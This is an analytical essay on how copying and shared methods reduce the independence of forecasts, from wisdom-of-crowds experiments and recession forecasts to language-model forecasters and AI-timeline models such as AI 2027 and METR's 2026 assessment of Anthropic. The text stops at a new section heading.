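The best-known experiment on copying is *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011). They asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise each answer over five rounds. Between rounds, some participants saw the group's average answer, some saw everyone's answers, and a control group saw neither. Participants who saw others' answers converged and grew more confident, but the group average did not become more accurate, and the correct answer more often lay near the edge of the range of answers or outside it.

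Farrell replied in the same year that social influence had made the individual participants more accurate. Both claims can be true. By the identity in the previous section, if the error of the average stays the same while the variance of the forecasts falls, the mean squared individual error falls by the same amount as the variance. For example, if everybody moves halfway to the group average, that average doesn't change, but the variance falls by three quarters. People who use the average are no worse off unless they take the narrower spread as a sign of greater certainty.

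The average forecast gets worse if people give too much weight to one person. Suppose ten independent forecasters each have a typical error of one doubling, and nine of them move halfway towards the tenth. The typical error of their average rises from 0.32 doublings to 0.57, making it only as accurate as the average of 3.1 independent forecasters. If the tenth person's typical error is half as large as the others', the same deference barely increases the error of the average, because the extra weight goes to better information.

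In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested how unequal influence affects the accuracy of group estimates. When participants had roughly equal influence on one another, exchanging estimates made the group average more accurate, even though the estimates became more similar. When one central participant influenced everyone else, the group's error was more likely to grow. The experiments used questions with known answers and participants who weren't professional forecasters, but they suggest that the harm from copying depends less on how much people communicate than on whose estimates they follow and how accurate those estimates are.

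### Economists' forecasts of recessions

Recessions are the best-documented case of consensus forecasts missing a change in trend. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters generally knew that a recession year would be worse than usual, but they greatly underestimated how bad until the year was almost over. Forecasts from private companies and official institutions were nearly identical, so comparing the two gave little warning.

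Part of this failure is unavoidable. Suppose an economy has an 85% chance of growing by 3% and a 15% chance of shrinking by 2%. The correct average forecast is growth of 2.25%, even though a recession is a real possibility. Ideal forecasters would publish numbers like this before almost every recession, and they would all be wrong together. A full probability distribution would show the risk of recession, which a point forecast leaves out.

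This can't fully explain the slow revisions. An ideal forecast changes only in response to news, so its past revisions don't help to predict the next one. An, Jalles and Loungani found that forecasters revised faster in recession years, but still too little to avoid large errors. One possible reason is that an economist who alone predicts a recession that never comes may suffer more than one who misses a recession along with everyone else. The economist William Nordhaus offered a psychological explanation in 1987, arguing that forecasters are reluctant to absorb news of any kind. An, Jalles and Loungani partly favour this view because forecasters also missed strong booms, which a special reluctance to predict bad news would not explain. A shared model that pulls every forecast back towards normal growth would produce much the same pattern, so the record doesn't show which explanation is right.

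The spread of forecasts may give some warning that a period is hard to predict. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, studied forecasts of US economic output in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that the average forecast tended to have larger errors when forecasters disagreed more, but Siqueira Neto and Fontanari later reported no such correlation. Even a wide spread would not show which way the trend is about to change.

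### Deference in AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach major milestones. Few people who discuss them have time to build their own, so people commonly defer to others, which is often sensible. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* argues that people then lose track of where their numbers came from. They treat each view they hear as an independent impression, even though their knowledge of the subject may all come "from the same (e.g.) ten people". This would make them overconfident and could lead groups of friends to converge on a date without good reason.

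The size of the effect depends on whether copied forecasts are counted separately. Suppose 100 people each give a date, but 60 of them, including one analyst, give that analyst's forecast, and the other 40 have equally accurate, independent views. A plain average of the 100 dates is only as accurate as an average of 2.7 independent forecasts. Counting each distinct forecast once would raise this to 41. The post therefore recommends that people say whom they are deferring to. One of its sample answers describes someone who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into another researcher's framework. That person's error could still be closely tied to the researcher's because they borrowed the model, even though they didn't copy a date.

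In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums responded to a post inviting readers to take a survey. They named the people they relied on most, second-most and third-most for AI timelines. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky were the next most common. The survey analysis put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments.

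These results support the concern about concentration but also show that many respondents believed they had views of their own. That belief is difficult to check, and one respondent later suspected that a supposedly independent view had mostly come from spending time around other people with opinions. The respondents chose to take part and weren't asked how much weight they gave to each name. The survey also took place more than two years before METR introduced its time-horizon measure, so it can't show whom people follow now.

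Some forecasters try to limit the problem by separating their own judgement from what they believe after listening to others. A note accompanying *broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives probabilities close to its writer's own view "to avoid deference cascades". The writer adds that this view is hard to separate completely from other people's, because it came partly from talking to many of them. If forecasters publish both estimates, readers can average the independent ones and still see each forecaster's best overall guess.

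### Forecasters who consult the same language models

Language models could make any of these problems worse. Developers train them on overlapping text, which gives them shared evidence, and with similar methods, which can give them shared ways of interpreting it. People who adopt their answers are copying from sources that may all make the same mistake. Spiro's three models had an error correlation of 0.77, which made them equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters.

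Spiro also tested whether such errors had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before that month with its first forecast from February 2023 onwards. The community had tended to move towards the models' answers, but also towards the eventual outcomes. After accounting for the movement towards the outcomes, Spiro estimated that the community had moved only 2.3% of the way to the models' forecasts, which was not significantly different from zero.

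The result is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7% to 7.3%. Detecting such an effect reliably would have taken about 500 questions. None of the three models existed in February 2023, when people had been able to use ChatGPT for only about two months. The study therefore provides little evidence about forecasters who now use AI models routinely.

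A language model's influence on forecasters is not necessarily harmful if it is small. Suppose ten independent forecasters all move 7% of the way towards a model that is as accurate as each of them and makes unrelated errors. The variance of their average falls slightly, from 0.100 to 0.091, because the model adds information. If they move halfway, it rises to 0.275. The danger comes from relying heavily on the model, or from using one that is less accurate than the forecasters or already shares their errors.

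Some evidence suggests that models share people's errors. Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus community and Spiro's models both put the probability of "yes" about 25 percentage points too high on technology questions. Across five subject areas, the human and model biases had a correlation of 0.87. The models had probably learned from the same public writing that influenced the forecasters, so the biases could be similar without either group copying the other. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only five subject areas and 16 technology questions.

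Newer measurements confirm that language models' errors are dependent, although the degree varies. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude and two Qwen models, without access to the news, on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The average correlation between the models' squared errors rose from 0.42 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 to 0.62 on those resolved from mid-2025. The increase was mostly among the Claude models, which gave similarly cautious answers when they couldn't draw on memory. These correlations shouldn't be used in the formula for the effective number, because squared errors show only whether models miss badly on the same questions.

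Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that even with access to search results, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities on 113 Metaculus questions, while Grok 4 differed more. Removing Grok 4 from the best five-forecast team reduced the team's score by about 1.7 points, compared with less than 0.1 for removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, even though Grok 4 ranked only third when used alone. Aitchison and colleagues gave every model the same research material for each question, so part of the similarity may come from shared evidence.

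Training itself can make models' errors more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared smaller models before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer that people prefer. The error correlation between copies of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. The questions came from a quiz about common misconceptions, which may produce more shared errors than real forecasting does.

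Improving the models may not make their errors less correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which more capable models had more correlated errors. As the previous section explained, this can happen because better forecasters have fewer private errors, so a higher correlation doesn't mean their forecasts are worse.

Models and human crowds seem to have less in common. *TimeSeek* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of ten models' errors and the size of prediction markets' errors. The model with the lowest correlation was also one of the weaker forecasters, so its different errors did not make it a good addition. None of these measurements is specific to forecasts of AI progress, where both people and models may start from the same published trends.

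## How independent the methods behind AI timelines are

People who publish AI timelines usually explain how they got their dates, so readers can find out which forecasts share an input years before anyone can check whether those forecasts were right.

### Which forecasts use which inputs

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, together with a model of when AI would become a superhuman coder. That milestone is slightly more demanding than the project's later Automated Coder (AC), which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's time-horizon method extended METR's trend to the horizon the authors thought a superhuman coder would have. It allowed for changes in the growth of computing power, for AI speeding up AI research, and for horizon doublings that become easier over time. The project's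 *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that median parameters gave dates in 2027 and 2028.

The most disputed assumption was superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. The argument for it is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually rise faster than any exponential. In *AI 2027*'s version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, ten doublings take 33 months, twenty take 44, and infinitely many take 50.

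A critic writing as titotal objected in 2025 that this makes the forecast insensitive to the data. Starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter adds about ten doublings, which delays a plain exponential forecast by 50 months but this one by only 11. The date then depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, so forecasters who assume the same shape will roughly agree even if their measurements differ.

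Another criticism is that *AI 2027* simply took its dates from METR's graph. The forecasters reply that the dates came first. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had a median of 2027 for the intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) when work began in the summer of 2024. By the time the scenario was published, his median had moved to 2028. METR published its graph in March 2025, so the graph can't have produced the original date. But the published model did use METR's series, and a forecaster who already expects 2027 may choose parameters that lead there. Evidence added to an existing forecast in this way only weakly confirms it.

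In December 2025, the project replaced this method with the AI Futures Model. The new model projects effective compute from the growth of computing power and research labour, plus the speedup that AI gives to its own development. Separately, it uses METR's data to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) would need. The team guessed what time horizon an AC would have, then extended METR's trend to find the effective compute at which models would reach it. The new model's median for a superhuman coder was 2032. The old and new forecasts both relied on METR's series but differed by about four or five years because of their other assumptions. The project attributed most of the change to better modelling of how AI automates research.

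The April 2026 revision shows how strongly the dates still depended on METR. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to METR's enlarged task suite and shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an AC from three years to one. His median for an AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

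The simple formula from the first section roughly shows how much each change mattered. From an 80% horizon of one hour, it takes 12.6 doublings to reach three working years, or 69 months if each takes 5.5 months. Shortening the doubling time to four months cuts 19 months from that total, and lowering the requirement to one working year cuts another six. In this simplified version, about three quarters of the revision comes from METR's trend.

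In February 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa published a simpler model derived from the AI Futures Model. It is based on compute growth and algorithmic progress, and its assumptions are deliberately conservative. Its median forecast for almost complete automation of AI R&D was late 2032. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also relied on METR's measurements, and compared a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025 with 185 days in 2024.

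Older forecasts couldn't use time horizons, so they estimated how much computation it would take to match the human brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050, Tom Davidson's later model gave 2040, and Epoch AI's GATE model gives 2034. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but both badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They assumed 30% a year, and it was about 200%. Cotra's figure came mainly from a single paper.

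Other forecasts don't use any of these series. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics, whose median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. It also cites an aggregate of the Metaculus and Manifold forecasting platforms, which put the chance at 50% by 2030. The project also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue, about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, which would reach $100 trillion at the end of 2031. Economists often start from productivity, which doesn't require a date for human-level AI. For example, if AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and their work is 60% of the wage bill, output rises by 18%.

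Some arguments for long timelines accept that AI research may soon be automated. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that many people with long timelines expect progress to slow after that, because AI would still need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. A steeper time-horizon trend is only weak evidence against this argument.

| Forecast | Main inputs | Result |
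|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s timeline model, April 2025 | METR's time horizon, with allowances for compute, automation and faster doublings | Superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | METR's time horizon, compute, research labour | Superhuman coder in 2032 |
| AI Futures Model, April 2026 | The same, with METR's newer data | AC in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
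| Kwa's simplified model, February 2026 | Compute, algorithmic progress | Almost full automation of AI R&D in late 2032 |
| Brain-based models by Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI | Compute, algorithmic progress, estimates of the brain's computation | 2050, 2040 and 2034 |
| Revenue extrapolation, December 2025 | AI companies' revenue | $100 trillion a year by the end of 2031 |
| Survey of AI academics, 2023 | Respondents' judgement | 2047 or 2116 |
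| Metaculus and Manifold | Participants' judgement | Even chance by 2030 |
| Arguments from bottlenecks | Slow data collection outside AI research | Later dates, often without a figure |

Compute is a more widely shared input than the time horizon, since every model in the table that simulates AI development needs it. The table may also understate how much people rely on METR. Surveys don't formally use its graph, but respondents may have seen it, and their answers don't show how much it influenced them.

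### Three methods that gave the same date

By the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project wanted alternatives to the time horizon because its members didn't know what horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the threshold for an AC.

Their favourite was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the method extrapolates uplift minus one. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an AC would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. In this simple version, the AC arrives in May 2028.

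The revenue method starts with an estimate of how the leading AI developer's annual revenue rises with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. The method then adds a guess of how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC.

The full model gave similar dates with each of the three thresholds. In the update on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo wrote that he was struck that the methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", and that this made him slightly more confident. A fourth method compared real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. If events continued at 75% of the scenario's speed, an AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo noted that these dates also agreed with the others, and settled on a median of November 2027.

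This reasoning has a respectable form. Scientists trust a measurement more when different instruments give the same value. It requires these premises:

1. Each method tells us something, meaning that it is more likely to point to a given date if the AC really will arrive around then.
2. The methods' errors have different causes, so a mistake in one would not move the others.
3. Nobody chose the parameters, deliberately or otherwise, so that the results would match.

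If all of these hold, it would be a strange coincidence for the methods to agree on a wrong date.

The parameters deserve some trust because Kokotajlo guessed them before anyone calculated the results, and the authors tried not to look at results while choosing. But they admitted that they might still have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting its parameters. Experienced forecasters also have a fair idea of where a growth rate leads, and can estimate growth from 2 to 20 in steps of five months without a computer.

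Treating the methods' errors as separate is much harder to defend, because the three methods are parts of one model. Each method only sets the level of effective compute at which an AC becomes possible. The model then uses the same path of effective compute for all three to work out when AI developers will reach that level. The path depends on assumptions about chips, research staff and how much AI accelerates research. If it rises too slowly, all three dates are too late. Brendan Halstead, the third author, noted that the input series were rough and that nobody had updated them since the previous December, so an error in them would have affected every method.

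The thresholds overlap as well. In the model, the ECI is a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute. The revenue method relies on the ECI directly, and the uplift method uses it less visibly. In September 2025, heavy users of Claude Code at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 1.25. Seven months later, an Anthropic staff survey gave a geometric mean of 4. Uplift minus one had apparently grown twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-run trend on its version of the ECI. Correcting for this raises the estimated doubling time to about 3.5 months.

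Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months instead of the survey-based 3.5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought it was longer. This moved the simple model's date from November 2027 to May 2028. Greenblatt had earlier used METR's time horizons to judge the speed of AI progress, so some of METR's influence may have entered the uplift method through his intuition.

The revenue method also relied heavily on judgement. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The AI Futures Project expected Anthropic's tenfold annual growth to slow and used median growth rates of five- to sevenfold. Those rates are reasonable guesses, but a forecaster with a different view of AI progress might have chosen others.

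Even the comparison with *AI 2027* wasn't entirely independent, partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading a scenario they had written themselves. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) first estimated that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and by August their scorecard also included estimates of software R&D uplift.

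Kokotajlo's median for an AC was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three had the same methods available, and their final forecasts included adjustments outside the model. Their medians differed by up to 26 months, whereas changing the method barely changed Kokotajlo's date. Lifland lengthened the model's forecast to allow for unknown mistakes, while Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%.

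### How dependence reduces the weight of agreement

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Updating on the evidence means multiplying the odds of the hypothesis by this ratio. Suppose each method is three times as likely to point to late 2027 if an AC will arrive around then as it is if one won't.

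If the methods are independent, the ratios multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and someone who started at 50% should become 96% confident. If two of the methods are copies of the third, the combined ratio is only 3, and the correct probability is 75%. For cases in between, if the methods' errors follow a normal distribution and all three methods give the same reading, the combined ratio is 3 raised to the power of the effective number of forecasters.

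| Error correlation | Effective number of methods | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 27 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 10.5 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 75% |

Nobody has measured the correlation between the August methods, but they all follow the same path, which limits how much their agreement can support the date they give. Each method's date has one error from its threshold and another from the path. Suppose each error is typically 12 months and the two are unrelated. A single method's date would then typically be off by 17 months. Averaging three methods with independent thresholds would reduce this only to 14 months, because averaging doesn't reduce the error from the shared path. If the thresholds were partly dependent, the improvement would be smaller.

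The time horizon is a poor guide to what an AC requires, but Kokotajlo had some reason to worry less about this after uplift and revenue gave a similar threshold. A small increase in confidence about the threshold was therefore defensible. The agreement was almost no evidence that the path was right, because a mistake there would have left the three dates just as close together.

### What climate scientists do with related models

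Climate scientists have studied this problem for longer. Research centres run their models on the same scenarios. They borrow code from each other and build new models from old ones, but many studies average the results as if the models were independent. In 2011, Masson and Knutti grouped climate models by the similarity of their simulated temperature and rainfall. Models from the same centre were alike, and so were models from different centres that shared an atmospheric component. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson later traced the code of 167 models and sorted them into 12 main families. They proposed weighting models by family and ancestry so that an often-copied model doesn't dominate the average.

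Some of the methods behind AI timelines derive from others. The AI Futures Model builds on the brain-based forecasts, since it also projects compute and converts algorithmic progress into effective compute. Its April, August and November versions derive directly from it, and Kwa's simplified model is closely related. The forecasts from all of these models therefore come from a single family of methods. Surveys and arguments from bottlenecks use different methods, although a survey respondent may have read about the AI Futures Model.

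Common ancestry among models is more worrying in AI forecasting than in climate science. Climate models share well-tested physics, and researchers can check them against more than a century of observations. If related climate models agree because they all conserve energy, the shared assumption does no harm. By contrast, the AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses, and nobody has yet observed an AC to check them against.

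### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A serious test of the shared path came in November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

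METR concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main published measurement, scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

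The cause of the acceleration mattered to forecasters as much as its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

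The public data allow more than one interpretation. dprkay (2026) redrew the AECI graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a jump with no lasting change in slope could explain the data if only public models are counted. The unreleased models that METR included make that explanation harder to believe.

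Some other evidence supports METR. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, with a central estimate just under 2 that Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. These figures came from the same company as the AECI scores, so they add less than a similar finding at another developer would.

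### What the November revision shows about August

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier, naming the assessment as the biggest influence on the change. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its rate without AI. METR's figures imply roughly the same rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large in November 2026.

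Their new forecasts focused on a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that can take over all AI research from people. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%. By November, they all thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

METR's finding concerns the speed of AI research. All three August methods shared that part of the path, so comparing their dates could not have revealed the problem. Kokotajlo had partly deferred to Greenblatt about uplift. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. If METR is right, deferring to him pulled the August forecast in the wrong direction.

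The surprise doesn't prove that the August date was wrong. No AC had arrived by early December 2026, so November 2027 could still be accurate. The surprise also doesn't show that the three thresholds were wrong, because an event with a probability just under 4% happens about once in 25 occasions, and METR's figure is an estimate with a wide range.

Some made-up but plausible numbers illustrate how far a forecaster might update. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in August that the model described the speed of AI research roughly correctly, and thought an acceleration of 1.7 or more had a 40% chance if the model was wrong. If the forecaster treated METR's result as fact, their confidence would fall to 29%. If they instead allowed a 10% chance that METR's study would give such a result when the true acceleration was below 1.7, their confidence would fall only to 54%. The redactions make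 it hard for outsiders to estimate the chance of such an error.

The authors looked for mistakes in both the parameters and the structure of the model but couldn't reach a strong conclusion, so their explanation is still tentative. The August argument had a weakness that anyone could have found from the model's description. An example of what it could hide came in November.

### Whether November's methods are more independent

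Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and most pointed to 2027. Some of these methods extrapolate trends in research taste (skill at choosing research directions and interpreting experiments) or labour uplift (the speedup in researchers' own work).

| Method | Predicted date of a SAR | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Extending research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress and a simplified AI Futures Model |
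| Extending labour uplift | Mid-2028 | People's own reports of how much AI speeds them up |
| Extending automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its R&D tasks |
| Extending uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Software R&D uplift and the ECI |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | The assumption that AI progress keeps accelerating without more compute |
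| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 | Simulations that match METR's estimated acceleration |

These methods are more varied than August's. Benchmark scores, staff opinions and records of automated tasks can each be wrong for a different reason. An employee may exaggerate their own speedup without affecting a benchmark, and a developer can tune a model to a benchmark without changing how much work it does in the office. The methods also disagree more, with dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

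Most of the methods depend on what happened at one company, Anthropic, in about one year. The filtered model keeps only simulations that reproduce METR's acceleration, so it can't provide independent support for METR's finding. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the same model. Three others use Anthropic's automation figures or reports of uplift. If Anthropic is unusual, or if the past year was, several forecast dates will be wrong together. The forecasters also assembled these methods after METR's finding had surprised them, when they already had reason to expect earlier dates.

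Forecasts may share an error about the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental compute alone would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. Anthropic had good reason to expand experimental compute, because more productive researchers can make use of more experiments. If this expansion explains much of the acceleration, AI accounts for less of it, and forecasts that assume AI's contribution will keep compounding are too early.

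An apparent match between two kinds of evidence illustrates the difficulty. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must speed up researchers to double the overall rate of progress. Algorithms are only one input to progress, so they would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms. Under a simple model that gives labour and experimental compute similar importance, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speedup of about 12.

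The two figures come from different kinds of measurement, so their agreement is better evidence than the agreement in August. But Cotra had considerable freedom in getting from 2 to 10, and called the result very uncertain. The staff figure came from informal polls answered with emoji, which METR gave little weight. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic should prefer to lose 98% of its researchers rather than give up its best models. If experimental compute grew faster than usual, a much smaller speedup would be enough, and the two figures would no longer match.

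Many forecasters outside the AI Futures Project changed their views in the same weeks, often after reading the same document. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) strongly shortened timelines based on METR's findings, and Davidson's toy model is one of the six in the table. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation figures, as Lifland and colleagues did, and noted that the result agreed with other methods. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments. Careful people consult each other, and acknowledging it makes the connections easier to see. Because of these connections, counting the people who moved to 2027 would exaggerate the evidence.

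The revisions weren't unanimous. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and argued that many people were only catching up with earlier statements by Anthropic and OpenAI. Todd had found in October that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, so a large correction could be right even if a single document prompted it.

Evidence from other developers would be a better test, and the little that exists suggests a slower acceleration. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its best models instead of GPT-5.2, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3 times in researchers' work and only 1.10 to 1.12 times in overall progress. The comparison was with an older model, so it understates the total effect of AI. But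 Tadepalli finds Google DeepMind's results on research automation closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If the November methods had used data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, most of their dates would probably have been later.

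## The acceleration of 2024 to 2026 and who missed it

METR's November 2026 assessment changed many forecasts because it found a recent speedup at one company. The published trends had already steepened around 2024, and many forecasters spent the next two years deciding whether to believe the new slope. The error from keeping the old slope is simple to calculate.

Suppose a forecaster assumes that a quantity doubles every d₀ months, but it really doubles every d₁ months. After t months, the forecast includes t/d₀ doublings and the quantity has gone through t/d₁. The forecast is therefore too low by

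t(1/d₁ − 1/d₀) doublings.

Suppose three people forecast growth by assuming doubling times of 6, 7 and 8 months, and the true doubling time is 4 months, which means eightfold growth in a year. All three forecasts will be too low.

| Assumed doubling time | Forecast growth in a year | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.0-fold | −1.0 |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | −1.3 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | −1.5 |

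All three forecasts are too low, their average by a factor of 2.4. If the true doubling time had been seven months, the average would have been almost exactly right. The spread of the forecasts is the same in both cases, so comparing them in advance would not reveal the error. A longer forecast doesn't help either, because the spread and the error both grow in proportion to time. After two years the average is too low by a factor of 5.8.

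If the trend changes partway through the forecast period, only the months after the change add to the error. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four in the middle of the year, a forecaster who assumed seven months would end the year 0.6 doublings too low.

### METR's changing estimates

When METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, the possible acceleration in 2024 was hard to confirm. After leaving out single-step tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. They also tried other curves and reported that an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, which would have meant a rising growth rate.

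METR's January 2026 revision gave different results. It listed doubling times from the old and new task suites side by side, with 95% confidence intervals for some.

| Models released | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2019 didn't change, partly because METR reused the oldest models' earlier scores instead of retesting them. A line that starts in 2019 also mixes several years of slower growth with the faster recent years, so it can still have a seven-month doubling time when current growth is about twice as fast.

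Much of the difference between the two suites came from remeasuring old models. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says the trend is somewhat sensitive to this mix. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend since 2023 would have expected 2.2 doublings in the next year before the revision and 2.8 after it.

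Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information for the update's main figure, a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is much shorter than seven months but longer than the 89 days in the January table. The successive figures therefore don't show the trend speeding up with every report, and they cover different periods and use different tasks.

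### Why the bend was hard to see

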